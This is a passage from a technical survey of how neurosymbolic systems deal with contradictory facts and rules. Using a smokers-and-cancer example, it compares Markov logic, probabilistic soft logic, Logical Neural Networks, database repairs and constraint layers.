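In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) attributed the problem to missing negative examples, since the 2024 study had trained only on cases that obey the constraint. They represented each light with a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and trained DeepProbLog on 3,200 pairs labelled only by whether they obeyed the constraint. The system learned to recognise both digits, but without the negative examples it classified every light as off, even when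 both were on. They also tried a network with a separate output for each of the four combinations, which doesn't assume independence. For pairs that obeyed the constraint, it put most of the probability on the same output whichever pair it was given.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, answered that the negative examples had made the task too easy. A pair that breaks the constraint must be two 1s, so its label reveals both digits. They changed the label to whether the two digits differ, which leaves a reasoning shortcut, meaning a wrong reading of the images that still gives every label correctly. A network can swap 0 and 1 throughout. All twenty independent models learned to predict the labels, and eleven of them had swapped the digits. The best response to such data is to give each reading a probability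 of 0.5, but an independent model can't do this and still predict the labels.

Models without the assumption could do so if trained with a loss that spreads probability evenly over the digit pairs that fit the label. The table compares them on both tasks. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. An autoregressive model takes the first digit into account when it predicts the second.

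| Model and loss | Digits right, traffic lights | Calibration error, traffic lights | Calibration error, "digits differ" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, semantic loss | 99.9% | 0.2 | 55.0 |
| Four outputs, even spread | 75.7% | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| Autoregressive, semantic loss | 99.9% | 0.1 | 55.0 |
| Autoregressive, even spread | 88.8% | 15.0 | 10.2 |

The results support the proof, but dropping the independence assumption did not always prevent overconfidence. The autoregressive model with semantic loss was as overconfident as the independent one. The versions that represented uncertainty recognised fewer digits when the labels were sufficient to determine them.

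Later work, including *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) and *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), accepts the mathematical result. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how widely it applies. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires note that DeepProbLog extends a language that can express any distribution, so independent basic facts don't limit what a program can represent. van Krieken and colleagues agree, but reply that this expressiveness requires adding facts to the program, and that standard benchmarks come with fixed programs. Marra and colleagues call independence a modelling choice whose limits apply only to models built on it.

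In the smokers example, one extra fact per person is enough to make smoking and cancer depend on each other while the basic facts stay independent. Let u(x) be a hidden susceptibility, true with probability 0.5 and independent of smoking, and let x have cancer exactly when x smokes and u(x) is true. If half the people smoke, a quarter are expected to have cancer, and all of those smoke, as in the first group. The implication then has probability 0.75 and the conditional has probability 0.5. The record for f no longer contradicts anything, because f is a smoker for whom u is false. The person i gets a 50% chance of cancer. However, the rule is no longer "whoever smokes has cancer", and someone has to supply or estimate the 0.5.

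### Which reading fits which knowledge base

Degrees of truth suit vague predicates. The choice of operators is then a modelling decision, and "somewhat a smoker and somewhat not" needn't be absurd. In a register of diagnoses, a value between 0 and 1 can only express uncertainty, so the system has to represent how the facts depend on each other. It also needs enough cases to estimate the risk. If two of four smokers have cancer, a standard 95% confidence interval for the risk runs from about 7% to 93%.

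A classifier's output can serve as a probability once someone has compared it with known answers. Nobody has done this for the fourteen people, so the 2016 network's 0.86 for "i has cancer" is only a confidence score. When the data can't settle a question, comparing separate training runs may be more informative than any one output. Each of the twenty models that learned whether digits differ gave its reading high confidence, but they split eleven to nine. An average over the runs would be close to 0.5, which reflects that the data can't settle the question. BEARS, a method that van Krieken and colleagues discuss, trains an ensemble of models for this reason.

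Some knowledge bases need both degrees of truth and probabilities. If "smokes" is a matter of degree and "has cancer" is not, the rule linking them should give the probability of cancer for each level of smoking. None of the fuzzy implications represents such a rule, because each treats its two inputs as the same kind of number.

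## Weights on rules and bounds on truth values

The hidden susceptibility u(x) reconciled f's record with a link between smoking and cancer, but someone had to supply its probability of 0.5. Markov logic attaches a weight to every rule and can learn the weights from data. Probabilistic soft logic (PSL) also weights its rules, but its statements take truth values between 0 and 1. Logical Neural Networks (LNN) keep bounds on truth values instead. All three can work with facts and rules that contradict each other. The IBM researchers who built LNN compared it with LTN and Markov logic on the first group of the smokers example.

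### Markov logic

In classical logic, a world in which even one instance of one rule fails is impossible. Richardson and Domingos, in *Markov Logic Networks* (2006), made such a world less probable instead. Each rule has a weight, and the probability of a world is

P(world) = (1/Z) exp( Σ wᵢnᵢ )

Here wᵢ is the weight of rule i, nᵢ is the number of its instances that are true in that world, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each false instance of rule i divides a world's probability by e^wᵢ. In their version of the smokers example, the cancer rule has weight 1.5, so each smoker without cancer makes a world about 4.5 times less probable, and two such smokers make it about 20 times less probable.

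Take one person and only the cancer rule. There are four worlds, and the rule fails in one of them.

| World | Probability at weight w | At w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes, has cancer | e^w / (3e^w + 1) | 0.31 |
| Smokes, no cancer | 1 / (3e^w + 1) | 0.07 |
| Does not smoke, has cancer | e^w / (3e^w + 1) | 0.31 |
| Does not smoke, no cancer | e^w / (3e^w + 1) | 0.31 |

A smoker therefore has cancer with probability e^w/(1 + e^w), which is 82% at a weight of 1.5. As the weight grows, this probability approaches 1 and the rule becomes a classical one. At a weight of 0 the rule has no effect. Giving the rule a negative weight is the same as giving its negation, "x smokes and does not have cancer", a positive one.

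Weights let evidence accumulate. Suppose friendship is symmetric, the spreading rule has a weight of 1.1, and we don't know whether a particular person smokes. Each friend who smokes adds 1.1 to the logarithm of the odds that the person smokes, and each friend who doesn't smoke subtracts 1.1. The probability that the person smokes is 75% with one smoking friend, 90% with two, and 50% with one friend who smokes and one who doesn't. However, a weight learned among people with two friends each may be far too strong among people with two hundred.

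The formula adds up instances instead of averaging them, so trivially true instances can't make a violation count for less. Adding ninety-two non-smokers without friends would multiply the unnormalized probability of every world by the same factor, and dividing by Z would cancel that factor. In LTN, the same ninety-two people would have raised the score of the cancer rule to 0.97.

### Learning a weight from eight people

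Two of the four smokers in the first group have cancer. If p is the probability that a smoker has cancer, the probability of these four records is p²(1 − p)², which is highest at p = 0.5. Setting e^w/(1 + e^w) to 0.5 gives w = 0, so on these records alone, the best weight for the cancer rule is one at which the rule has no effect. Four people are too few to determine the weight precisely. The 95% interval for the risk, 7% to 93%, corresponds to weights from about −2.6 to 2.6.

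A weight of 0 also seems wrong for another reason. None of the four non-smokers has cancer, so smoking and cancer do go together in the records. But the cancer rule holds for a non-smoker whatever their health, so with this rule alone a non-smoker's risk is 50% at any weight. Richardson and Domingos found it useful to add each predicate as a formula of its own. Adding "x has cancer" with a weight v makes the log-odds of cancer v for a non-smoker and v + w for a smoker. Fitting both weights to the eight people gives a different answer:

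| Model | Weight of the cancer rule | Smoker's risk | Non-smoker's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer rule alone | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| With "x has cancer" added | grows without limit | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 0.41 | 40% | 31% |

The penalty in the last row is a bell-shaped prior with mean 0 and variance 1, which Richardson and Domingos used in their experiments. All three rows use the same data, in which half of the smokers are exceptions to the rule. The weight measures what the rule adds to the other formulas in the model, so it can't be used to judge the rule on its own. Richardson and Domingos note more generally that once formulas share variables, a weight no longer corresponds to one formula's probability.

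### Contradictory facts in Markov logic

Markov logic is typically used to compute the probability of one statement given others. The recorded facts are usually among those given, so they stay fully true. In every world that agrees with the records, f smokes and has no cancer, so the cancer rule fails for f. The penalty for this failure is the same in all those worlds and cancels out, so the prediction for i depends only on the weights. With the cancer rule alone and a weight of 0, the prediction is 50%, whereas LTN gave 0.86.

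If the records themselves may be wrong, one can enter them as weighted formulas too. Give each of f's two facts a weight of 3, which on its own would mean 95% confidence in the record, and give the cancer rule a weight of 1.5. The four worlds for f then have these probabilities:

| What is true of f | Probability |
|---|---|
| Smokes, no cancer (the rule has an exception) | 69% |
| Smokes, has cancer (one record is wrong) | 15% |
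| Does not smoke, no cancer (the other record is wrong) | 15% |
| Does not smoke, has cancer (both are wrong) | 1% |

Each recorded fact now has a probability of 84%, and the rule holds for f with a probability of 31%. LTN's values for the same statements were similar, at 0.81, 0.81 and 0.38. The table also shows how probable each diagnosis is, which LTN's three separate degrees of truth do not. The diagnosis still depends on the weights 3 and 1.5, which nothing in f's record determines.

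Richardson and Domingos tested their method on a real knowledge base about the University of Washington's computer science department. Four volunteers from the department wrote the rules, such as that a student has at most one advisor, and the merged set of 96 formulas was inconsistent. The task was to learn from four research areas and predict who advised whom in the fifth. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a system ranks every true advising relationship above every false one.

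| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Volunteers' rules with learned weights | 0.215 |
| Volunteers' rules without weights | 0.059 |
| Naive Bayes, a purely statistical method | 0.054 |
| Learned weights, with extra rules that a program found in the data | 0.152 |
| Learned weights, with the volunteers' rules as refined by that program | 0.011 |

For the version without weights, they counted only the worlds that satisfied as many rule instances as possible, since no world satisfied them all. Weights more than tripled the score of the same rules. Even the best score is low in absolute terms, which they attribute partly to gaps in the database. The last two rows are a warning that weights don't protect a system from bad rules. (The final row also includes the volunteers' original rules.)

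The main drawback is the amount of computation. Exact answers require summing over an enormous number of worlds, so Richardson and Domingos approximated probabilities by random sampling. They estimated that learning weights in the standard way would take between 20 and 400 days. It took them under twenty minutes to maximise the pseudo-likelihood instead, which is the product of each fact's probability given the recorded values of the facts that share a rule instance with it.

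### Probabilistic soft logic

PSL avoids most of this cost by letting each statement take any value from 0 to 1. *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* defines a penalty for each instance of a rule, its distance to satisfaction. With s for "x smokes" and c for "x has cancer", the penalty for the cancer rule is

w × max(s − c, 0)

or the same with the maximum squared. Apart from the weight, this is the rule's error under the Łukasiewicz implication. A function with this shape, flat at 0 and then rising in a straight line, is a hinge loss. The probability density of a set of values is proportional to exp(−total penalty), so the most probable values are those with the smallest penalty.

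The total penalty is convex, so any point with no better point nearby is a best point overall. An optimiser therefore can't get stuck in a poor solution the way LTN did at the start of about one run in five on digit addition. LTN's penalty isn't convex because neural networks compute its truth values.

PSL with unsquared penalties solves a relaxed version of MAX SAT, the problem of satisfying as many weighted statements as possible. The relaxed version allows truth values to be fractions. Finding the most probable world in Markov logic is a case of MAX SAT, which no known method always solves quickly. Goemans and Williamson proved in 1994 that if one turns each fraction y into true with probability y/2 + 1/4 and false otherwise, the expected satisfied weight is at least three-quarters of the best possible.

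Suppose each of the three statements about f has a weight of 1. The best possible total is then 2, and the relaxed solution makes both facts half true. Rounding sets each fact by a fair coin toss, so the expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.75. A further procedure fixes the facts one at a time, choosing the truth value with the higher expected total. Making "f smokes" true raises the expected total to 2, while making it false lowers it to 1.5. After that, the total is 2 whether "f has cancer" is true or false. The guarantee covers only the amount of weight satisfied, so it does not determine whether f is an exception to the rule or has a wrong health record.

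A weight also has a different effect in PSL than in Markov logic. For i, who smokes, the cancer rule alone has its smallest penalty when "i has cancer" is 1, whatever the rule's positive weight w. A lower value requires an opposing rule, such as "x does not have cancer" with weight v. If both penalties are squared, the most probable value is w/(w + v), so equal weights give 0.5. The most probable values depend only on the ratio of the two weights.

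PSL also lets users combine strict and weighted rules and choose how to treat missing facts for each predicate. It treats a missing statement as false if the predicate is closed and as unknown if the predicate is open. In the smokers example, "smokes" could be closed, because the records cover everybody, while "is a friend of" and "has cancer" should be open. The rule that friendship is symmetric could be strict. "Everyone has a friend" is harder to express. PSL can require that each person's friendship values add up to at least 1, but thirteen friendships with a value of 0.08 each would meet that requirement, just as a single friendship with a value of 1 would.

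### Combining rule weights with embeddings

Both systems, as described so far, represent a person only by name, so nothing carries over between two people with similar records unless a rule connects them. pLogicNet, which Qu and Tang introduced in *Probabilistic Logic Neural Networks for Reasoning* (2019), combines Markov logic with embeddings by alternating two steps. In one step, an embedding model learns from the recorded facts and from what the weighted rules imply, then predicts the missing facts. In the other, the system adjusts the rule weights to fit both the recorded and the predicted facts.

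ExpressGNN, from *Efficient Probabilistic Logic Reasoning with Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), makes its predictions with a graph neural network. The network computes each object's vector from those of its neighbours, so it needs few parameters even for a large knowledge base. But two objects with the same surroundings get the same vector, as e and f would in the smokers example if the network's input included only smoking and symmetric friendship. ExpressGNN therefore adds a second, freely trainable part to each vector.

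Learning weights from predicted facts can be circular, because a rule's own predictions may be counted as evidence for it. If the cancer rule starts with a positive weight, the system predicts cancer for i and n. If it then counts these predictions as records, four of six smokers have cancer, and the best weight for the cancer rule alone rises from 0 to 0.69. Counting each prediction in proportion to its probability avoids this. The risk p must then satisfy (2 + 2p)/6 = p, whose only solution is the original 50%.

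### Bounds instead of single values

*Logical Neural Networks* describes a network (LNN) with one unit for each basic statement and one for each "and", "or", "not" and "if" in the rules. LNN doesn't use vectors for people. Each unit stores a lower and an upper bound on a truth value. A statement known to be true has the bounds [1, 1], one known to be false has [0, 0], and an unknown one has [0, 1]. If the lower bound is above the upper, the unit has received contradictory information.

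Inference runs through each rule in both directions. An upward pass computes bounds for a formula from bounds for its parts. A downward pass starts from the bounds for the whole formula and all but one of its parts, and computes bounds for the remaining part. With the Łukasiewicz operators, the conflict about b arises as follows:

1. "a smokes" and "a is a friend of b" both have the bounds [1, 1], so the upward pass gives their conjunction [1, 1].
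2. The spreading rule also has the bounds [1, 1]. The downward pass therefore gives "b smokes" a lower bound of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.
3. The record that b does not smoke gives "b smokes" an upper bound of 0.
4. The lower bound exceeds the upper bound by 1, which is the size of the contradiction.

New information can only raise a lower bound or reduce an upper one, so the bounds can't oscillate. The contradiction about b spreads to other people, but only through the rules. For example, b's friend c now has a lower bound of 1 for smoking too. No rule connects the contradiction to k's health, so "k has cancer" keeps the bounds [0, 1].

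Training then removes the contradictions by loosening the bounds on facts and rules. The loss is a fraction whose numerator is 1 plus the total size of the contradictions. Its denominator is 1 plus two terms, one for agreement with the recorded facts and one for tight bounds. The term for tight bounds is essential, because a network in which every statement had the bounds [0, 1] would have no contradictions but would also contain no information.

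A variant of LNN produces bounds on probabilities. If the initial bounds are consistent with at least one probability distribution, the computed bounds for any formula contain its probability under every such distribution. For two statements with a probability of 0.5 each, the bounds on "both are true" are 0 and 0.5, the limits Elkan gives. The guarantee doesn't apply to a contradictory knowledge base until training has loosened its bounds enough to make them consistent.

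The IBM researchers also tested whether contradictory bounds can locate an error in a larger knowledge base, a standard benchmark with 102,707 facts about a university. They added a false rule stating that people receive degrees from persons and a true one stating that no person is a university. The bounds of the false rule became contradictory, LNN reduced that rule's influence, and the system answered all 14 benchmark queries correctly. The researchers planted only one error, and finding it did not require a long chain of reasoning.

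### Three systems on the first group

For the smokers example, the IBM researchers trained LNN on the first group for 100 epochs, once with the five original rules and then again with three more. They compared its results with LTN's published scores and the weights from Alchemy, a Markov logic program.

| Rule | LTN satisfaction | LNN bounds, five rules | Markov logic weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a friend | 100% | 100% | 6.88 |
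| Nobody is their own friend | 98% | 83 to 98% | 0.26 |
| Friendship is symmetric | 90% | 96 to 97% | none |
| Smoking spreads between friends | 96% | 65 to 100% | 3.53 |
| Smoking causes cancer | 77% | 57 to 100% | −1.35 |

All three systems rank the cancer rule lowest, but the columns measure different things. The LTN score is an average over instances in one grounding, which Serafini and d'Avila Garcez trained on all fourteen people. The LNN bounds are limits on the rule's truth value. The Markov logic weight is the change in log-odds from one more true instance, so it has no maximum. It also depends on the other seven rules that Alchemy used. On its own, a weight of −1.35 would give a smoker a 21% risk of cancer, although half of the recorded smokers have it. "Nobody is their own friend" has a weight of only 0.26, even though the data contain no exception to it. The IBM researchers caution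 that the weights are not directly comparable to truth values.

They do compare LTN and LNN on the spreading rule, and criticise LTN for scoring it at 96% despite the evidence against it. The score is high because LTN averages over all pairs, whereas LNN takes the lowest instance for "for all". They suggest that LTN may have missed the conflict because it didn't fully infer that friendship is symmetric. That can't be the main reason, since the two failed instances, from a to b and from g to h, use friendships in the recorded direction.

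The bounds on individual facts are more informative than the scores of the rules.

| Statement | LTN | LNN, five rules |
|---|---|---|
| f smokes | 0.81 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| f has cancer | 0.19 | 0.16 to 0.42 |
| e smokes | 0.84 | 0.80 to 1 |
| e has cancer | 0.85 | 1 |
| b smokes | 0.13 | 0 to 0.39 |
| a is a friend of b | 0.95 | 0.66 to 1 |
| b is a friend of a | 0.45 | 0.63 to 1 |

LNN gives g the same bounds as f. These two are the only people whose smoking can no longer be completely true or completely false, so a reader can quickly find the conflict with the cancer rule. In LTN, f and e look almost alike. LNN also inferred the other direction of all eight friendships, with lower bounds of at least 0.63.

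But LNN loosened the bounds more than necessary. The lower bounds of 0.58 for "f smokes" and 0.57 for the cancer rule imply a lower bound of 0.58 + 0.57 − 1 = 0.15 for "f has cancer", close to the reported 0.16 and well below the upper bound of 0.42. With the same bounds on the two facts, the cancer rule could have kept a lower bound of about 0.84 without contradicting f's record. The bounds also don't show whether f's record or the rule is at fault, since training loosened both.

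The systems can also be compared by their outputs for the same person. The LTN row below is from the 2016 experiment. The other rows are calculations that use only the cancer rule, with a weight of 0 for Markov logic, any positive weight for PSL, and the trained lower bound of 0.57 for LNN.

| System | "i has cancer" (i smokes) | "k has cancer" (k does not) |
|---|---|---|
| LTN | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Markov logic | 50% | 50% |
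| PSL | 1 | any value from 0 to 1 |
| LNN | 0.57 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Only the Markov logic figure for i reflects how many recorded smokers have cancer. Its figure for k is poor because, as explained earlier, this one rule has no bearing on non-smokers. PSL and LNN both leave k's health undetermined. PSL's optimiser would still return a particular value, which a user might mistake for a prediction, whereas LNN's output explicitly marks the value as unknown.

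The comparison in *Logical Neural Networks* includes no test of predictions on held-out facts. Its results show that LNN can remove contradictions, but not that LNN predicts more accurately than the other two systems.

### Two bad rules and the closed-world assumption

The three additional rules came from Alchemy, which searched the data for patterns. In words, they are:

6. If x is a friend of y and y smokes, then y is a friend of x or x smokes.
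7. If w is a friend of x and of y, and z is a friend of x, then z has cancer.
8. If z is a friend of y, y of w, and w of x, then y does not smoke.

Different letters may stand for the same person, so rule 7 implies that anyone who is a friend of somebody has cancer. Together with the rules that friendship is symmetric and that everyone has a friend, rules 7 and 8 imply that everybody has cancer and nobody smokes. Yet Alchemy gave rule 7 a weight of 4.33 and rule 8 a weight of 9.68, the highest of all the rules.

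With these eight rules, LNN started with 121 contradictions: two from the spreading rule, two from the cancer rule, 51 from rule 7 and 66 from rule 8. The first four match the four failed instances in the first group. Counting the failed instances of rules 7 and 8 by hand, with the eight recorded friendships made symmetric, also gives 51 and 66.

Training removed all 121 but loosened the bounds. The lower bound for symmetry fell from 96% to 51%. "b is a friend of a" ended between 0.23 and 0.99, and "c is a friend of a", which should be false, ended between 0 and 0.88. These bounds are consistent mainly because they are so wide. In a second run, the researchers kept the weights inside the rules fixed, and the same two statements ended at 0.49 to 1 and 0 to 0.39. They suggest that learning those weights may reduce the loosening. It did so slightly for rules 7 and 8, the two rules for which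 loosening was most justified.

The IBM researchers suspect that a closed-world assumption explains the high weights, and a count supports this. If Alchemy received the friendships in one direction only, as the 2016 paper lists them, and treated every missing statement as false, rule 7 holds in 22 of the 25 instances whose premise is true. The premise of rule 8 is then true only once, for the chain from a to b to c to d, and the rule holds there because b doesn't smoke. Both bad rules therefore fit the one-directional data well. Symmetry fails for all eight friendships, which would explain why the symmetry rule has no weight in the comparison.

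In Markov logic, Richardson and Domingos make the closed-world assumption, that missing facts are false, only when they learn weights from a database. Their definition of a world's probability doesn't depend on it, and a query can leave any number of facts unknown. In one version of the university experiment, they withheld who was a student and who was a professor, and the volunteers' rules with learned weights scored 0.224, about the same as before. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez nevertheless state that Markov logic works under the closed-world assumption, and the IBM researchers write the same about the wider family of models to which it belongs. Richardson and Domingos separately assume that the named objects are the only ones that exist, although they describe how to relax this when the number of unnamed objects is finite.

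In the first group, even the closed-world assumption about missing facts would have caused almost no errors if each of the eight friendships had been entered in both directions. The records cover everyone's smoking and health, and they settle every friendship between two different people once friendship is treated as symmetric.

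## Removing, enforcing or tolerating contradictory statements

Markov logic, PSL and LNN handle a contradiction by weakening a rule to a tendency or treating a fact as only partly true. A database administrator would be more likely to look for a wrong record and delete it. Methods that take this second approach keep every statement either true or false, and the oldest of them removes facts until the rest are consistent.

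### Repairs

*Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases* (Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki, 1999) uses repairs to define which answers one can still trust when a database breaks its own rules. A repair is a consistent version of the database that differs as little as possible from the original, and an answer is consistent if it is true in every repair. Wijsen's *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases* gives the example of a table where supplier S2 has status 10 in one row and 15 in another, although each supplier may have only one row. Deleting either row repairs the table. Supplier S1 has status 20, so "S2 has a lower status than S1" is true in both repairs, but "S2 has status 10" is true in only one.

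Deleting "as little as possible" can mean deleting the fewest facts or making a maximal repair, in which no deleted fact can be put back without restoring a conflict. Suppose we know only that i smokes and has two friends, j and m, who don't. Deleting "i smokes" removes both conflicts with the spreading rule, and so does deleting the two friendships. Both repairs are maximal, but only the first deletes the fewest facts. Lopatenko and Bertossi (2016), in *Complexity of Consistent Query Answering in Databases*, study repairs with the fewest changes, which had received less attention than maximal ones.

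Databases usually follow the closed-world assumption, so a repair may also have to add facts, such as the missing direction of a friendship. Under the open-world assumption, only deletions are necessary. In *Inconsistency-tolerant Semantics for Description Logics*, Lembo, Lenzerini and colleagues define repairs for such knowledge bases as the maximal subsets of the facts that are consistent with the rules. They assume that the rules are consistent with each other and never delete a rule.

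### Four deletions

The first group of the smokers example has 44 facts: eight about smoking, eight about cancer and 28 about friendship. The four failed rule instances found earlier suggest that three deletions might be enough, because "g smokes" appears in two of them. But deleting that fact doesn't make g a non-smoker. The smoker a is a friend of g, so the spreading rule makes g smoke again. Following such chains gives four conflicts that have no fact in common:

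1. f smokes, and f does not have cancer.
2. g smokes, and g does not have cancer.
3. a smokes, a is a friend of b, and b does not smoke.
4. e smokes, a is a friend of e, a is a friend of g, g is a friend of h, and h does not smoke.

In the last conflict, smoking spreads from e to a, then to g and then to h. Every repair has to delete at least one fact from each conflict, so it needs at least four deletions. Exactly three sets of four are enough:

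| Deleted facts | What the remaining facts and the rules imply |
|---|---|
| Friendships ab and gh; f and g do not have cancer | a, e, f and g smoke and have cancer |
| Friendships ab and ag; g smokes; f does not have cancer | a, e and f smoke and have cancer; g does neither |
| a, e, f and g smoke | Nobody in the group smokes |

The repair in the top row leaves the four smokers with no friends except each other, so smoking can't spread any further. However, it also leaves h without a recorded friend, and the other non-smokers in the group are all recorded as not being h's friends. Since everyone has a friend, h's friend must be outside the group. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez allow this, but if only these eight people existed, the repair would need a fifth deletion. The repair in the bottom row avoids this problem because neither of the two troublesome rules applies when nobody smokes.

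Those two repairs share 36 facts. In both repairs, b, c, d and h neither smoke nor have cancer, while a and e have cancer. Both also keep six friendships (ae, af, ag, bc, cd and ef) and all twenty non-friendships. The repair in the middle row also deletes ag, so all three share 35 facts.

Depending on the repair, f either smokes and has cancer or does neither. None of the repairs allows a smoker without cancer, which is what the records contain. If f really is a healthy smoker, all three are wrong, because the rules were fixed in advance and only the records could be changed. Deleting the spreading and cancer rules instead would keep all 44 facts. In *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Nentidis, Akasiadis and colleagues (2025) describe a generalisation that lets repairs remove rules too, but most methods they survey treat the rules as correct. They consider this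 reasonable for large knowledge graphs, where the facts far outnumber the rules and people check them less carefully.

Counting deletions also makes the result depend on how the data was entered. Entering each friendship in both directions adds no information, given the symmetry rule, but removing a friendship then takes two deletions. The repairs in the top and middle rows now need six deletions each, and the only smallest repair is the one in which nobody smokes. Lembo and colleagues found a related weakness in maximal repairs. In their example, Felipe is listed as both a driver and a mechanic, which the rules forbid, and as driving a Ferrari. "The Ferrari is a car" holds in every repair if it was recorded separately, but not if it only follows from the fact that Felipe drives it. They propose a variant that first adds everything that follows from any consistent part of the data.

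Knowing which records are more reliable can settle the choice. If we trust the smoking records completely, only the repair in the top row remains, and f has cancer. If we trust the health records instead, only the repair in the bottom row remains, and f does not smoke. Nentidis and colleagues also describe a cruder method, possibilistic logic, which gives each fact a degree of certainty and discards everything at or below the level where contradictions occur. If the smoking records were the least certain, this method would remove all eight of them, including the four about non-smokers.

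### Answers that hold in every repair

Without such information, one can accept only what holds in every repair. With smallest repairs, this means that b does not smoke and that f's health is unknown. Much less holds in every maximal repair, because a fact does so only if it belongs to no minimal conflict, and the chains of friends connect most of the records to some conflict. Even "d does not have cancer" conflicts with the facts that a smokes and that a, b, c and d form a chain of friends. Only the twenty non-friendships and the two cancer diagnoses remain, 22 of the 44 facts.

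Reasoning from this common part of the repairs can give different conclusions from reasoning within each repair and comparing the results. For example, every maximal repair contains at least one of "f smokes" and "f does not have cancer", so the statement "f smokes or f does not have cancer" is true in every repair, but it doesn't follow from the 22 shared facts. *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (2020) also considers "brave" answers, which need to hold in only one repair. Brave answers can contradict each other, as "a smokes" and "a does not smoke" do here.

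The second group needs two more deletions, and there are four ways to choose them. Two of the repairs keep "i smokes", so i has cancer in them. The other two delete it, which leaves unknown whether i has cancer. A cautious system therefore makes no prediction about i, although default rules predict cancer and LTN gave "i has cancer" a value of 0.86. It makes no prediction about k either, because "k has cancer" holds in none of the repairs. Reporting both cautious and brave answers would show a user whether the records conflict or just lack information.

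Cautious answers can be slow to compute. Each person like f, with one record of smoking and one of good health, allows two choices, so a hundred such people with no friendships between them would give about 10³⁰ repairs. Lembo and colleagues prove that deciding whether a single fact holds in every repair is coNP-complete even in a very simple rule language, so no known method is fast on all large inputs. Reasoning from the shared facts is fast in the same language, because a program can delete every fact that belongs to a conflict without choosing which to keep. *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026) lists similar results, including that finding brave answers is fast in simple languages but NP-complete in a somewhat richer one.

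These are worst cases, and practical shortcuts exist. *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases* describes rewriting the question so that an ordinary search of the unrepaired data returns only consistent answers. Nentidis and colleagues report another method that accepts whatever follows from the shared facts, rejects whatever holds in no repair, and sends only the remaining cases to a solver. In experiments, so many answers came from the shared facts that the full calculation was feasible.

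### Networks whose outputs obey the rules

A repair changes the data, whereas a constraint layer changes what a network can output. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the last layer of a network with one that computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here y is a complete set of true-or-false outputs for the input x, and q is the probability the network gives y before the rules are applied. The factor c is 1 if y obeys the rules and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the sum of q × c over all possible y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

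The earlier network gave "f smokes" a probability of 0.8 and "f has cancer" 0.3. The cancer rule forbids the world in which f smokes but doesn't have cancer. Removing that world, which had a probability of 0.56, leaves a total of Z = 0.44. Dividing the remaining probabilities by Z lowers the probability that f smokes to 0.55 and raises the probability that f has cancer to 0.68. The layer never outputs the forbidden combination, regardless of what the network learned.

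Ahmed and colleagues represent both q and c as circuits of sums and products, which can express dependence between outputs. Prediction time grows in proportion to the size of the combined circuit. They report higher accuracy than competing methods on tasks such as finding the lowest-weight path across a map, where a network without the layer often produces disconnected pieces of path. *MultiplexNet* (2021) obtains its guarantee by splitting the rules into alternatives and giving the network one output branch for each. For the cancer rule, one branch would make f a non-smoker and the other would give f cancer. *CCN+*, by Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, is another way to make any network comply with a given set of requirements.

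All such guarantees assume that at least one output obeys the rules. If the rules are unsatisfiable, c is always 0, so Z is 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. Semantic loss is infinite for such rules, so training cannot reduce it. A fuzzy loss remains finite, which is why LTN can train on a contradiction. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a set of puzzles to test how well language models write rules. They removed the unsatisfiable puzzles because unsatisfiable rules make a constraint layer useless.

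The five rules about smokers are satisfiable, so a layer could use them, but the training data would cause a problem. The layer gives f's recorded combination, smoking without cancer, a probability of exactly 0. The usual loss for a labelled example is the negative logarithm of that probability, so this one example would make the loss infinite. Somebody would have to repair the data or revise the rule before training.

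Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, tested whether layers are the best way to enforce rules. One alternative was to train a plain network and then use a solver to flip the fewest outputs needed to satisfy the rules. Another was a sequential network, which predicts each output from the ones before it and is not given the rules. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a plain network. More clauses per output leave fewer permitted answers.

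| Clauses per output | CCN+ layer | Solver repair | Sequential network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0 | +3.9 | +7.5 |
| 3 | 0.0 | +2.9 | +6.2 |
| 4 | −1.6 | +1.6 | +3.1 |

The sequential network performed best and broke the rules in 1.1% of cases in the top row, compared with 10.5% for the plain network. Unlike the other two methods, however, it can't guarantee that its output always follows the rules. The benefit of the solver also shrank with more data, from 6.1 points with 400 training examples to 1.7 with 16,000.

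Buleshnyi and colleagues did not include the semantic probabilistic layer, so the results don't show how it would have compared. They generated the data so that every example obeyed the rules. A network could learn the rules from the examples, and it made sense to correct an answer by moving it towards the rules. That correction might not make sense with f in the data. Given the complete records of the first group, with friendships in both directions, a solver that flips as few values as possible would turn all four smokers into non-smokers.

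### Both true and false

One can also leave the contradiction alone and change the logic. In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a four-valued logic for computers that receive information from several sources. It records evidence for a statement separately from evidence against it, so a statement can have evidence of one kind only, of both kinds or of neither. The connectives work as follows:

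- "Not" swaps the evidence for and against.
- "And" has evidence for it if both parts do, and evidence against it if either part does.
- "Or" has evidence for it if either part does, and evidence against it if both parts do.

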